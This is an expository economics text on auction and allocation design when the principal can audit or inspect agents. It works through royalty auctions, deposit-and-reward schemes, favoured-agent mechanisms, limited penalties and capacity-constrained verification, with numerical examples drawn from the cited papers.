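Doubling both c and ϕ doubles the cost of each audit and the rent it saves, so the audit rule stays the same for any type that wins, but revenue rises. In the one-buyer example, moving from c = 0.1 and ϕ = 0.5 to c = 0.2 and ϕ = 1 keeps the audit cutoff at 1.0 and raises revenue from 0.413 to 0.520.

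The theorem also covers a change in the seller's beliefs about a bidder's type. She becomes more optimistic, in the relevant sense, if the hazard rate f/(1 − F) falls at every type, meaning that the density at that type falls relative to the share of types above it. Each type then has a lower virtual value, wins less often, and faces a higher royalty cap if it wins.

Suppose the seller learns that the firm's type could be as high as 1.4 instead of 1.2, with all values still equally likely. The lowest type that buys rises from 0.467 to 0.533, and the highest type worth auditing rises from 1.0 to 1.2. A firm of type 1.1, which would have paid the lump sum, now takes the royalty. More high types might now imitate it, so auditing it saves more rent.

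### When audits are free

When audits cost nothing, the seller audits every winner, and the virtual value is θ − (1 − ϕ)(1 − F(θ))/f(θ), which is the earlier formula for auditing every winner with the audit cost removed. She takes a share ϕ of the income as a royalty and auctions the remaining share for cash. The winner's upfront payment is 1 − ϕ times the lowest type with which it could have won. With a single buyer, revenue is 0.72/(2 − ϕ) for any ϕ up to 0.8, which gives 0.36 without royalties and 0.48 when ϕ is one half. One buyer with free audits brings in more revenue than two unaudited bidders with no reserve only if ϕ is above 0.65.

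Bernhardt and colleagues reach the same virtual value from different assumptions. In their auctions, bidders pay cash plus a royalty at a rate fixed in advance, and the seller can check income for free. The royalty reduces a bidder's rent to 1 − ϕ times what it would be if bidders paid only cash.

Because rents are smaller, the seller also has less reason to handicap strong bidders. In the earlier example, bidder A, with a value of 8, beats bidder B, with a value of 17. Free audits and a ϕ of one half change the virtual values to 7 for A and 10.5 for B, so B wins. If ϕ were 1, the bidder with the higher value would always win.

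### What the seller has to estimate

Before choosing prices, a seller needs estimates of the following inputs.

- **The audit cost c.** If she offers the two contracts designed for a cost of 0.1 and audits turn out to cost 0.2, she earns 0.36, no more than in a cash sale. The cost depends on what the contract makes her check. Kong, Perrigne and Vuong (2022), in *Multidimensional Auctions of Contracts*, note that Louisiana charges oil royalties on revenue because a royalty on profit would require close monitoring of costs.

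- **The penalty sensitivity ϕ.** Guessing too high is much worse than guessing too low. Suppose the true ϕ is 0.4, as in the earlier diversion example. A seller who designs for 0.4 earns 0.391. If she designs for 0.5, every buyer takes the royalty contract and diverts all its income, and she is left with the upfront payments minus the cost of pointless audits, about 0.108.

- **How much the winner's effort matters.** Diversion may not be the tightest limit on the royalty. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration*, find that when an asset is worth nothing without the winner's effort, even the weakest winner must keep a positive share of its value. If the seller's own effort is the essential one, she can take the whole value from sufficiently weak winners. Effort can also change which auction format earns the most, as Bhattacharya, Ordin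 and Roberts (2022), in *Bidding and Drilling under Uncertainty*, show for oil leases in the Permian Basin.

- **The distribution of each bidder's type.** Past bids can help. Kong and colleagues work backwards from the cash and royalty that oil companies offered in 568 Louisiana auctions to what each company must have believed about its lease. They need two numbers per company, its expected production and its costs. If one number were enough, stronger companies should have offered more cash and lower royalties, but bids with more cash tended to have higher royalties too. A seller who sees this pattern should doubt a design that ranks bidders by a single type.

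- **How income varies with type.** The two-contract menu requires additive luck, so the seller needs to know whether strong firms gain more from a good year than weak ones do.

- **The number of bidders and their cost of taking part.** When entry is costly, treating identical bidders alike may be a mistake. Bernhardt and colleagues study bidders who know their values before they pay to enter. For two bidders with values between 9 and 12, an entry cost of 1 and a 50 per cent royalty, their formula has one bidder always enter and the other enter only if its value is at least 11. Without the royalty, the second bidder's threshold would be about 10.7.

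## Inspecting a bidder's value or cost instead of later income

In the licence auction, an audit finds what the asset earned. Because of luck, that income is an imperfect measure of what the firm knew when it bid. Sometimes the principal can check the bidder's knowledge directly. For example, before work starts, a builder's quotes and payroll records show roughly what a job will cost. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann note that the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and buildings for the federal government, evaluates such cost data before it awards construction contracts.

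Unlike an income audit, an inspection of a bidder's value or cost can prove whether he lied or told the truth about his type. The principal can then pay a reward that no liar will collect, like the rebates in Border and Sobel's tax scheme.

Suppose the licence seller can pay 0.1 before the sale to learn the type of her single buyer. She offers him a choice between paying 1.1 with no inspection and paying whatever an inspection shows the licence is worth to him. He takes the fixed price if his type is above 1.1 and accepts the inspection otherwise. After inspection costs she earns 0.605 on average, compared with 0.36 in a cash sale and 0.413 from income audits at the same cost when ϕ is 0.5. She also earned 0.605 from income audits when ϕ was 1, because in both cases she can take everything she verifies.

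However, a bidder's expectations are harder to inspect than its income. A firm bidding for a patent licence may have a sales forecast on file, but it can also write a more pessimistic one to show the inspector. The designs below suit cases where the facts behind a bid leave evidence that an inspector can check.

### Deposits and rewards

Alaei, Belloni and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Auction Design with Deferred Inspection and Reward*, let the seller inspect only after she has allocated the item. Inspection is free, and each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to him. The auction has four steps:

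1. Each bidder reports a value and hands over the same amount as a deposit.
2. The seller allocates the item, with probabilities that depend on the reports.
3. She learns the bidders' true values.
4. She returns part of the deposit to a bidder who told the truth, and keeps the whole deposit of one who lied.

A bidder hands over the deposit whether or not he wins. But the deposit is only as large as the value he reports, so a bidder who reports a low value has little to lose.

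Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller sells for certain to anyone who reports at least 0.5. A buyer with a value of 1 can report 0.5. Inspection exposes him and he forfeits 0.5, but he still owns something worth 1. To keep him honest, the seller must leave him a rent of 0.5, the same as with a posted price of 0.5, so inspection gains her nothing from this buyer.

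She does better if low reports bring only a chance of winning. Let x(s) be the chance after a report of s. A buyer with value ν who falsely reports s gets

νx(s) − s.

If x(s) = s, this is never positive, because ν is at most 1. Nobody gains by lying, so the seller can charge an honest buyer his value times his chance of winning. A buyer with a value of 0.5 wins half the time, so the seller can keep 0.25 of his deposit and return the other 0.25. Her expected revenue is the average of ν², or one third, compared with a quarter from the best posted price.

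A reserve price misses this opportunity because it gives buyers with values just below it no chance of winning, even though a small chance would not tempt anyone to misreport their value. In the optimal auction, the chance of winning therefore rises continuously from zero as a buyer's value increases.

It also rises faster than x(s) = s, because the seller gains by letting the strongest buyers keep some rent. Suppose she raises x(s) slightly. The extra chance is worth s to an honest buyer with value s, and she can charge him for it. But some stronger buyer, with value ν, finds s his most tempting lie, and his rent rises by ν for each unit of extra chance. At the optimum the gain and the loss must match, once each is weighted by how many buyers have that value:

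s f(s) ds = ν f(ν) dν.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this condition gives a buyer with a value of 0.2 a 30 per cent chance of winning. The chance rises to 58 per cent at 0.4 and 83 per cent at 0.6, and buyers with values above about 0.76 win for certain. The table compares the three plans.

| One buyer, value between 0 and 1 (calculated) | Revenue | Buyer's rent | Lost through no sale |
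|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Chance of winning equal to the report | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Best plan with deposits and rewards | 0.381 | 0.034 | 0.085 |

The best plan earns about 50 per cent more than the posted price does, and it sells more often. Buyers with values below about 0.65 keep no rent.

With several bidders, raising one bidder's chance of winning lowers another's. Border's theorem specifies which combinations of winning chances are possible with a single item. Alaei and colleagues use it to find conditions under which their one-buyer solution extends to an auction.

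The design suits a platform that already sees its customers' sales. Amazon, for example, has let merchants bid for extra warehouse space since March 2023, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Turns FBA Into an Auction*. A merchant who reports how much the space is worth to him can't easily hide his later sales from Amazon. Alexandre Belloni lists the Amazon division that runs those warehouses among his affiliations.

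Outside such a platform, two of the assumptions are hard to satisfy. The seller has to learn the values of bidders who lost, but a loser never earns anything from the asset that she could check. She also treats any gap between report and finding as a lie, so a firm that honestly expects 0.9 and earns 0.7 would forfeit its whole deposit. If she forgave small gaps, every bidder would understate his value by as much as she forgave.

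### A seller who knows only the average value

The seller needs to know the whole distribution of values to set a bidder's chances of winning optimally. In *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, Bayrak and Bichler (2025) keep the deposits, free inspections and rewards but assume she knows much less. In their main case, she knows only that the value lies between 0 and 1 and that its average is at least μ. She wants the plan that earns the most under the worst distribution consistent with those two facts.

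If μ is at least about 0.315, she can guarantee herself μ/(2 − μ), and she can do it with a payment that rises in a straight line with the buyer's value. When μ is one half, the guarantee is one third and the payment, net of the reward, is

p(ν) = (8ν − 1)/9.

Because the payment rule is a straight line in the buyer's value, the seller's expected revenue depends only on the average value. Under any other rule, it would also depend on how values spread around that average. If the average is one half, her expected revenue is one third regardless of the distribution. Without inspections, she could guarantee at most about 0.19, and only by drawing her price at random.

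The seller can't guarantee more because no plan earns more than 1/3 under the worst distribution, where the value is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. She can earn 1/3 by selling to everyone at a price of 1/3. She can also sell to the low-value buyer with probability only 1/3, so that the high-value buyer has no reason to imitate him, and charge each buyer his full value for the item. That earns ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ × ⅓ = ⅓.

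The chance of winning still rises continuously with the buyer's value. It reaches 4/9 at a value of 1/4 and 5/9 at a value of 1/3, and buyers with values above 7/9 win for certain. Under the formula, the seller would pay buyers with values below 1/8, but she can charge them nothing instead without lowering her guarantee.

She can also keep the same chances of winning but charge each type the most it will pay, so that payments no longer follow a straight line. The guarantee stays the same, and she earns more under most other distributions. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the straight-line rule earns 0.333, the rule with maximum payments earns 0.372, and the plan tailored to that distribution earns 0.381. In this case, a seller who knows only the average gives up about 2 per cent of her revenue by using the rule with maximum payments instead of the tailored plan.

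Tailoring a plan to one distribution also risks earning less if the actual distribution is different. Bayrak and Bichler test the plan tailored to the even distribution on mixtures of that distribution and the worst-case one. Once the worst case makes up about a third of the mixture, the robust plan with maximum payments earns more than the tailored plan.

If the seller doesn't know the buyer's average value, no plan guarantees her anything, because the value might be zero. Bayrak and Bichler therefore have her minimize her worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the buyer's value ν and what she collects. Charging ν − 0.172 achieves this minimum, with a regret of 0.172 for every value.

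These results don't carry over neatly to an auction. With two bidders who each have an average value of at least one half, a numerical search finds a guarantee of about 0.495, or 0.480 if each payment must be linear in the bidder's own value. Under the plan that guarantees 0.495, a bidder's payment can rise with his rival's value even as his chance of winning falls. A revised version, *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection*, adds that the worst case with several bidders may involve correlated values.

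### Inspecting a supplier before production

In Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann's model, a government buyer inspects the supplier before work starts, so it can act on what it finds. The supplier knows its cost per unit, θ, and reports it. The government chooses how often to inspect each report, how much to buy and what to pay. Each inspection costs the government κ. The supplier can walk away even after an inspection, so if it is caught misreporting, it loses only its profit.

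The government pays an uninspected supplier exactly its reported cost and pays the whole rent only as a reward after an inspection confirms the report. If it paid uninspected suppliers any more, a supplier with lower costs could collect the extra money by making the same report.

Let x(s) be the probability that it inspects a report of s, and q(s) the quantity it buys if it doesn't inspect. A supplier with cost θ that claims a higher cost s gains s − θ on each unit, but only if it escapes inspection. Its rent must equal what it would get from its best lie:

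U(θ) = max over s of (1 − x(s)) q(s) (s − θ).

In Myerson's auction, the lies that matter are tiny. Here the tempting lies are large, because an uninspected supplier that overstates its cost by a cent gains only a cent per unit and gives up its chance of a reward. The rate at which the rent changes with θ therefore depends on how much the government buys from a quite different type, so the usual formula, which uses only the type's own quantity, no longer works.

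To solve the problem, Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann work out which lie tempts each type most. If V(q) is the value of q units to the government, the answer satisfies

(s − θ) f(θ) dθ = (V′(q(s)) − s) f(s) ds.

This is the same kind of balance as in the deposit auction. The right side is what the government loses by buying a little less from suppliers with cost s, and the left side is the rent it saves on the suppliers tempted to imitate them.

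In one of their examples, costs range from 1 to 2, low costs are somewhat more common, and an inspection costs about 0.41. The government must inspect every report with a probability of at least 10 per cent. The tempting lies and rents in the table are calculated from their formulas.

| True cost | Chance of inspection | Quantity if not inspected | Efficient quantity | Most tempting lie | Average rent |
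|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.248 |
| 1.37 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.80 | 0.112 |
| 1.80 | 30% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.027 |
| 2.00 | 64% | 0.33 | 0.50 | none | 0 |

No supplier wants to falsely report a cost below 1.38, because even the lowest-cost supplier would rather report a higher one. Reducing the quantity for those reports would save no rent, so the government buys the efficient quantity. Without inspection, it would do so only for the lowest-cost type. For costs between 1.38 and 1.64, the government keeps inspections at the minimum and reduces the quantity. Above 1.64, it inspects more than the minimum and also reduces the quantity, buying only two thirds of the efficient amount from a supplier it doesn't inspect. When an inspection confirms the report, the government always buys the efficient quantity, because a supplier that lied could not get that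 outcome.

The government never inspects any type with certainty. If it inspected every claim in some range, no supplier would imitate those types, so it could skip a few inspections without making the lie attractive. The inspection probability doesn't always rise with the claimed cost. In another example, the quantity falls so steeply with cost that the highest claims tempt fewer suppliers, and the inspection probability falls over part of the range.

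Without the 10 per cent minimum, the problem has no solution. Inspecting a supplier with a cost of 1.37 deters nobody and only serves to deliver the reward. In the example, that supplier gets 1.00 to cover its costs if the government doesn't inspect, and about 2.12 if it does. With a minimum of 1 per cent, the reward on top of its costs would have to rise from 1.12 to about 12.3, and the government would gain by lowering the minimum further. This is Becker's argument with rewards in place of fines. The model has no cap on rewards, though a supplier's right to walk away limits its losses. A real agency would struggle to justify paying a contractor thirteen times its costs for telling the truth.

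The advice on quantities still holds, since they don't depend on the minimum. The case for some reward also holds. In the Baron and Besanko model of a regulated supplier, the regulator can't leave the supplier with a profit after an inspection, and Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann show that no optimal plan has this feature. The random inspections are less robust because they again depend on commitment. In a related model without payments, *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) finds that a principal with limited commitment does best to inspect either with certainty or not at all.

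The same reasoning applies to a seller who can buy data about a customer. She charges an unchecked customer the full value he reports. If she checks and finds he was honest, she sells him a better version of the product at a discount, which can be so large that she pays him.

### Tests that small lies can pass

An inspection may also fail to find anything. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann's results still hold if the government knows when an inspection has failed and failure is equally likely for every supplier and every report. Many tests don't meet these conditions. For example, an engineer who reviews a firm's plans will usually notice that it has halved its forecast, but may miss a cut of 5 per cent.

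Ian Ball and Deniz Kattwinkel study tests of this kind, which a bidder passes with a probability that depends on his true type. The licence example shows how such a test changes the rent. Suppose an honest firm always passes, and a firm that understates its type by d passes with probability e^(−λd), where λ measures how sharp the test is. A firm that fails neither gets the licence nor pays anything. If q(s) is the chance that the seller offers the licence to a firm that reports s and passes, honesty requires

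U(θ) ≥ e^(−λ(θ − s)) × [U(s) + (θ − s) q(s)].

Without the exponential, this is Myerson's condition. A tiny lie almost always passes, so small lies matter again and the usual method works. The rent now grows at the rate q(θ) − λU(θ) instead of q(θ), because a firm with more rent has more to lose from failing the test. The virtual value becomes

θ − (1/f(θ)) ∫ e^(−λ(z − θ)) f(z) dz, with z running from θ to the highest type.

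Myerson's formula counts every higher type equally, but here a higher type counts for less the further it is from θ, because the test is more likely to catch it posing as θ. When λ is zero, the test is useless and the formula is the same as Myerson's. As λ grows, the virtual value approaches θ and the rent disappears.

Let λ be 2, so that a firm that understates its type by 0.1 fails the test 18 per cent of the time. If the test is free, the seller sells to every type above about 0.40, compared with 0.60 in a cash sale, and her revenue rises from 0.36 to about 0.44. She replaces the single price with payments that rise with type, such as 0.40 for type 0.4, 0.52 for type 0.8 and 0.80 for type 1.2.

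### Auditing the harm an advertiser causes

In *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026), advertisers bid for space on a platform, and their advertisements may harm other people, such as the buyers of a useless medicine. The auctioneer sees the bids but can learn the harm only from an audit after the auction, which doesn't check anything the bidder reported. The aim is to maximize total welfare (the winners' values minus the harm) rather than the seller's revenue.

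Suppose a seller of fake pills values an ad slot at $10 and would do $30 of harm if it won, while a bookshop values the slot at $8 and would do none. In a standard second-price auction, the pill seller wins and pays $8, and welfare is −$20. Now suppose every advertiser that enters faces an expected penalty that depends on its harm. The pill seller would gain only $2 from winning, so an expected penalty of $3 keeps it out and the bookshop gets the slot.

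The penalty depends on the harm and on whether the advertiser enters, but not on its bid. An advertiser that enters can't reduce the penalty by changing its bid, so it bids its true value as before. The audits affect only who enters. Parker and colleagues prove that the auctioneer can reproduce the outcome of any auction with such audits in one where everybody who enters bids truthfully.

A penalty for entering is poorly targeted because advertisers that lose the auction pay it too. If only winners paid, and the penalty equalled the harm, each advertiser would subtract the harm from its bid, and the slot would go to the one that added most to welfare. Parker and colleagues find that auditing the recipients can in principle achieve this.

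They also simulate auctions with data from Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. They roughly estimate that audits of political advertisements on one large platform would be worth between $1 million and $10 million a month, but they call the figure illustrative and warn against using it as a forecast.

The penalties in this model have no upper limit, so the auctioneer could rely on rare audits and huge fines, but a fly-by-night pill seller may be unable to pay them. The auctioneer must also want to reduce harm, because a platform that cares about revenue would be paying for audits that drive away its highest bidders.

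### What a dishonest bidder can lose

The last column compares the designs that raise revenue by applying each to the sale of the licence. It shows what the seller would earn from a single buyer if audits cost nothing. A cash sale would earn 0.36. The figure for the deposit design assumes that the buyer knows exactly what the licence will earn.

| Design | What the audit reveals | When it happens | What a liar can lose | Revenue with free audits |
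|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped royalty, ϕ = 0.5 | What the asset earned | After the winner has earned it | The royalty he hid | 0.480 |
| Deposit and reward | The bidder's value | After the allocation | A deposit equal to his report | 0.545 |
| Inspection before the deal | The bidder's value or cost | Before sale or production | The deal and any reward | 0.700 |
| Noisy test, λ = 2 | A pass or a fail | Before the allocation | The asset, if he fails | 0.440 |
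| Advertising audit | Harm to other people | After the auction | Nothing for lying; the penalty depends on harm | not comparable |

The seller earns 0.155 more by inspecting before the sale than after it, even though both inspections can reveal the same number. If she waits, a winner who lied already has the licence and risks only his deposit, which his lie made small. A seller who can check values before handing over the asset should therefore do so, unless checking early costs much more or the bidder doesn't yet know what the seller wants to verify.

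## Allocating by audit when bidders cannot pay

Funding agencies don't usually sell grants, and firms don't sell jobs. Every applicant wants the good, and without a price, only the risk that the principal will check deters a weak applicant from claiming to be the best.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, give several reasons for leaving payments out of the model. A firm gives its units budgets for particular work, so letting them spend that money on bids to lead a new project would defeat the purpose. A government that builds a hospital partly to serve the poor doesn't want to charge poor towns for it. The applicant who would pay most may also not be the one who would use the good best. If willingness to pay is unrelated to what the principal cares about, selling to the highest bidder is no better than choosing at random.

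### One favoured applicant

Suppose an agency has one grant and two research teams apply for it. Each team knows its value, meaning what the agency would gain by funding it. The agency knows only that the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It can learn a team's value by auditing the team at a cost c of 0.08, and a team caught lying gets nothing.

Without checks, the agency can only draw lots, which earns it 0.5 on average. If it knew both values, it would earn 0.667. It can always choose the better team by checking whichever team reports the higher value, which earns it 0.667 − 0.08 = 0.587.

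Ben-Porath and colleagues show how to improve on this plan. If both reports are below 0.08, a check costs more than the grant could bring in, so the agency should give the grant to team A without checking. Whenever team B reports less than 0.08, team A then gets the grant whatever it reports, so the agency doesn't need to check A even if A reports a high value. This raises the agency's payoff to 0.593.

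The improved plan is a *favoured-agent mechanism*. Team A is the favoured agent and gets the grant without a check unless a rival's report passes a threshold. If one does, the agency checks the team with the highest report and funds it if the report is true. The only remaining step is to choose the best threshold.

Suppose B has reported b. The agency can either fund A unchecked, which is worth 0.5 on average, or ask A for its value and check the higher of the two reports. A's value is below b with probability b, and it then falls short by b/2 on average. Being able to choose B instead is therefore worth b²/2, and the check costs 0.08. The two options are equally good when b²/2 = 0.08, which gives b = 0.4.

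In general, the critical value t* solves

E[t] = E[max(t, t*)] − c,

where t is the favoured agent's value. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives t* = √(2c). Ben-Porath and colleagues state the threshold in terms of a rival's value minus the cost of checking it, so here it is 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32. The agency funds A unchecked 40 per cent of the time, pays for a check 60 per cent of the time, and earns 0.608.

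The threshold doesn't depend on the number of rivals or on how values are distributed above t*, so the agency only has to judge how likely the favoured team is to be poor. Small mistakes do little harm; the agency loses about 0.002 if it requires B to report 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.4. Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study a principal who doesn't know the exact distribution.

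Honesty is a best choice for both teams, even if each knows the other's report. If B's value is below 0.4, B gets nothing whether it reports honestly or exaggerates, because the agency would check an exaggerated report. A's report matters only when B has passed the threshold, and in that case A can't win without being checked.

### Why no other rule does better

Let p(t) be an applicant's chance of getting the good when it reports t, and q(t) its chance of getting the good after a check. A liar who reports t succeeds only if it escapes the check, which happens with probability p(t) − q(t). This probability is the same whatever the liar's true value. So nobody lies as long as it is no larger than w, the lowest chance that any type of this applicant has when it is honest. The principal saves money by checking no more than this requires, so she sets q(t) = p(t) − w. Her expected payoff from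 the applicant is then the average of

p(t)(t − c) + wc.

If the principal guarantees even the worst type a chance w of winning, she saves wc in audit costs, but she must sometimes give the good to a weak applicant. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that, for a given threshold, it is optimal to give the whole guarantee to one applicant. In the example, w is 0.4 for team A and zero for team B. Since the teams look alike, the agency could also draw lots to decide which one to favour.

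When applicants differ, the principal favours the one with the highest t* − c. This tends to be an applicant whose prospects are better or less uncertain, or who costs more to audit. If checking team B costs 0.125 instead of 0.08, its t* is 0.5 and its t* − c is 0.375, so B becomes the favoured team. Applicants therefore have a reason to make themselves harder to check, which leaves the principal worse off.

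The favoured agent may be unlikely to get the good. In one of the paper's examples, the favoured agent has an average value of 1 and is very expensive to check. Its rival's value lies between 0.99 and 1.99, and checking the rival costs almost nothing. The rival passes the threshold nearly every time, so the favoured agent gets the good only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time.

If the principal can use the good herself, she may not favour any bidder. In the grant example, an agency that could earn 0.5 by keeping the money would keep it unless a team reported at least 0.58 and passed a check.

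An auction would do better than these audits if willingness to pay tracks value closely enough. Suppose an auction would pick the best team with probability r and a random team otherwise, and the agency doesn't mind who ends up with the money. With two teams, the agency would get 0.5 + 0.167r on average, which is more than the 0.608 it gets with audits if r is above about 0.65. With ten teams, r would have to be above 0.80, because the agency still pays for at most one check but finding the best of ten teams is worth more than finding the better of two.

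### When a liar keeps part of the prize

An employer often learns how good a new hire is only after some months of work. It can dismiss someone who lied, but it can't take back the wages already paid. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study this kind of allocation in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. The principal learns the winner's value for free after the allocation and can then destroy a share d of what the prize is worth to the winner, so a liar who wins still keeps the remaining 1 − d.

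If the employer hired whoever made the highest claim, everyone would make the highest possible claim. A weak applicant has almost no chance if he is honest, so he would exaggerate in the hope of earning a few months' wages. Average applicants would then have to exaggerate too, and then strong ones, so the employer would end up choosing at random.

To keep applicants honest, the weakest one's chance of winning must be at least 1 − d times the strongest one's. If d is 0.8, the weakest applicant must have at least a fifth of the strongest one's chance. The principal therefore has to give weak applicants some chance and limit the chance of the strongest.

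With few applicants, the best way to do this is to accept only claims within a set range. The highest claim wins, and the principal breaks ties at random. With two applicants, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and d = 0.8, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formulas give a range from 0.367 to 0.836. An applicant who claims the bottom of the range wins only if the other does too and loses the tie, which happens 18.4 per cent of the time. An applicant who claims the top wins 91.8 per cent of the time, and a fifth of that is also 18.4 per cent.

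As the number of applicants grows, the range shrinks. With three applicants it runs from 0.663 to 0.703, and with four or more a single bar of 0.691 replaces it. The principal then shortlists everyone above the bar and a few randomly chosen applicants below it, and draws the winner from the shortlist by lot. If the shortlist is empty, she draws from all the applicants. With four applicants, she should shortlist about 11 per cent of those below the bar. An applicant above the bar then has a 56 per cent chance of winning, compared with 11 per cent for one below it.

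Having more than four applicants doesn't raise the principal's payoff, which stays at 0.691. Each additional applicant lowers the weak applicants' chances, and she has to lower the strong applicants' chances in proportion. She could discard all but four applications at random and do just as well. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk note that job forums have many stories of personnel departments doing something similar.

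### Costly checks and limited penalties together

*Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li 2016, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2020) combines the two problems. Each check costs c, and a liar who is checked loses only a share d of the prize. When the penalty is smaller, the principal has to check more often to deter the same lie, so the effective audit cost is c/d, much as the ratio c/ϕ determined the audit rule in the royalty auction.

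Let c be 0.08 and d be 0.8, so the effective cost is 0.1. With two applicants, one threshold is enough, as in the favoured-agent mechanism. The higher effective cost raises this threshold from 0.4 to √0.2 (about 0.447). If both reports are below the threshold, the principal chooses a winner at random and checks neither applicant. Otherwise the applicant with the higher report wins, and the principal checks that applicant with a probability that rises from 63 per cent for a report just above the threshold to 97 per cent for the highest possible report.

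This rule fails with three applicants. The weakest applicant would have about a 6.7 per cent chance of winning, because the other two would also have to be below 0.447 and he would then have to win the draw. If he claimed the highest value, he would almost certainly win and would keep a fifth of the prize even if the principal always checked him. The principal therefore has to add an upper threshold, above which she treats all applicants alike. The lower and upper thresholds are then 0.686 and 0.767. With four or more applicants, they merge into a single threshold of 0.738, and she uses a shortlist.

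The table compares the principal's average payoff under the different limits, calculated from the formulas in the three papers. A lottery would give the principal an average of 0.5 in every row.

| Applicants | Values known | Checks cost 0.08, liar gets nothing | Free checks, liar loses 80% | Checks cost 0.08, liar loses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.608 | 0.658 | 0.596 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.636 |
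| 4 | 0.800 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.638 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.829 | 0.691 | 0.638 |

With two or three applicants, the principal does better with free checks after the allocation than with costly checks before it. With four or more, she does better paying to check first, because she can then refuse the good to a liar.

The number of applicants also affects whether an auction beats audits. When checks are free but a liar keeps a fifth of the prize, an auction between two applicants does better only if it picks on merit at least 95 per cent of the time. With ten applicants, 47 per cent is enough. If checks also cost 0.08, the threshold is 58 per cent with two applicants and 34 per cent with ten. So where penalties are weak and many people apply, an auction may be better than audits even if price tracks merit rather badly.

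If the effective cost is too high, the principal shouldn't use checks. Under Li's condition, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, she should draw lots whenever c/d is at least 0.5. Below that level, a higher audit cost leads her to treat more of the weak applicants alike, which improves the weakest one's chance and lets her distinguish better among the strong. A smaller penalty has a less predictable effect because it raises the effective cost of checks but also limits how far the strongest applicant's chance can exceed the weakest one's. In an example with eight applicants and an audit cost of 0.4, the group of strong applicants whom the principal treats alike first grows and then shrinks as the penalty increases.

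Li also considers two groups of applicants that the principal can tell apart. If one group has better prospects, the principal favours it when there are few applicants and ignores the other group when there are many. If the groups differ only in how uncertain their prospects are, the principal favours the safer group when there are few applicants, as Ben-Porath and colleagues found. With many applicants, the principal favours the riskier group because it contains more of the very best applicants.

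### A fixed number of checks

Reviewers may have time to check only some files, even when another check would be valuable. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, consider a principal with several identical goods. Checking costs the principal nothing, but there are fewer checks available than goods. Their example is a country that issues work permits to skilled immigrants but doesn't sell them.

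Suppose there are two permits, one check and three applicants, whose values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Giving out both permits by lottery is worth 1.0 in total on average, and giving them to the best two applicants is worth 1.25. The principal could check the applicant with the highest report, give him a permit if he told the truth, and draw lots between the other two for the second permit. This plan is worth 1.125. Under it, an honest applicant always has some chance of a permit, while a liar who makes the highest claim is certain to be caught. Because honesty is strictly better than lying, the principal can sometimes award the second permit on merit without giving applicants a reason to lie.

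The optimal rule uses two cutoffs. An applicant gets a permit on merit if his value is above the lower cutoff and he ranks within the number of checks, or if his value is above the higher cutoff and he ranks within the number of permits. The principal gives out any remaining permits by lottery. In the example, the cutoffs are about 0.35 and 0.45, and the permits are worth about 1.223. A second check, which would let her verify both winners, could add at most 0.027. To match 1.223, an auction would have to pick the best two applicants rather than a random two about 89 per cent of the time.

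However, this rule relies on applicants not knowing how strong their rivals are. On average, an honest applicant with a low value gets a permit about 35 per cent of the time, and lying would give him no better chance. But if he knew that both rivals' values were above 0.45, he would know that no permit would be left for the lottery, so he would do better to claim a high value and hope that the principal used her only check on the other winner.

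In the favoured-agent mechanism, learning about rivals gives nobody a reason to lie. Erlanson and Kleiner note that this also holds for several goods, as long as the principal can buy any number of checks at a constant cost per check. If the number of checks is fixed, she should keep applications sealed and publish nothing that reveals how strong the applicants are.

### Applicants who can pay something

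In public housing, the government can charge a price, but some households that badly want a flat can't afford one. *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification* (Li, 2021) studies a government that wants its limited supply of flats to go to the households that value them most. Each household privately knows what a flat is worth to it and whether its budget is high or low. The government can check budgets at a cost, but it can't check valuations. It must cover the cost of checks and subsidies from its sales.

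Sometimes the government can allocate flats by price alone, without needing to check anyone's income. Suppose there are flats for 40 per cent of households, and valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The flats should go to households with valuations above 0.6, so the market price is 0.6. At that price the government collects 0.24 per household, which it can hand back to everyone in equal shares. Poor households can then afford the price if they have at least 0.36 of their own.

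Now suppose half of households are poor and have only 0.1. If the poor can't afford the market price, only the rich buy, and the price falls to 0.2. Even with an equal share of the proceeds, a poor household has only 0.18, so it still can't buy a flat. Every flat goes to a rich household, including some that value a flat at barely more than 0.2. The value of the flats to those who get them, averaged over all households, is 0.24. It would be 0.20 if the government allocated the flats by a lottery open to everyone, and 0.32 if they went to the households that value them most.

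The government can do much better without checking anyone, by combining cash with a lottery. Li's formulas imply that the best such plan gives every household about 0.20 in cash, and offers a 62 per cent chance of a flat for about 0.30 or a certain flat for about 0.52. Poor households can afford the lottery, and rich households with high valuations pay the full price, which finances the grants. The flats are then worth about 0.301 per household.

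Inspecting budgets lets the government give more to poor households, which receive larger cash grants and pay less for the lottery. The government inspects a random selection of the households that claim a low budget. It never inspects those that claim a high budget, since no household gains by overstating its budget.

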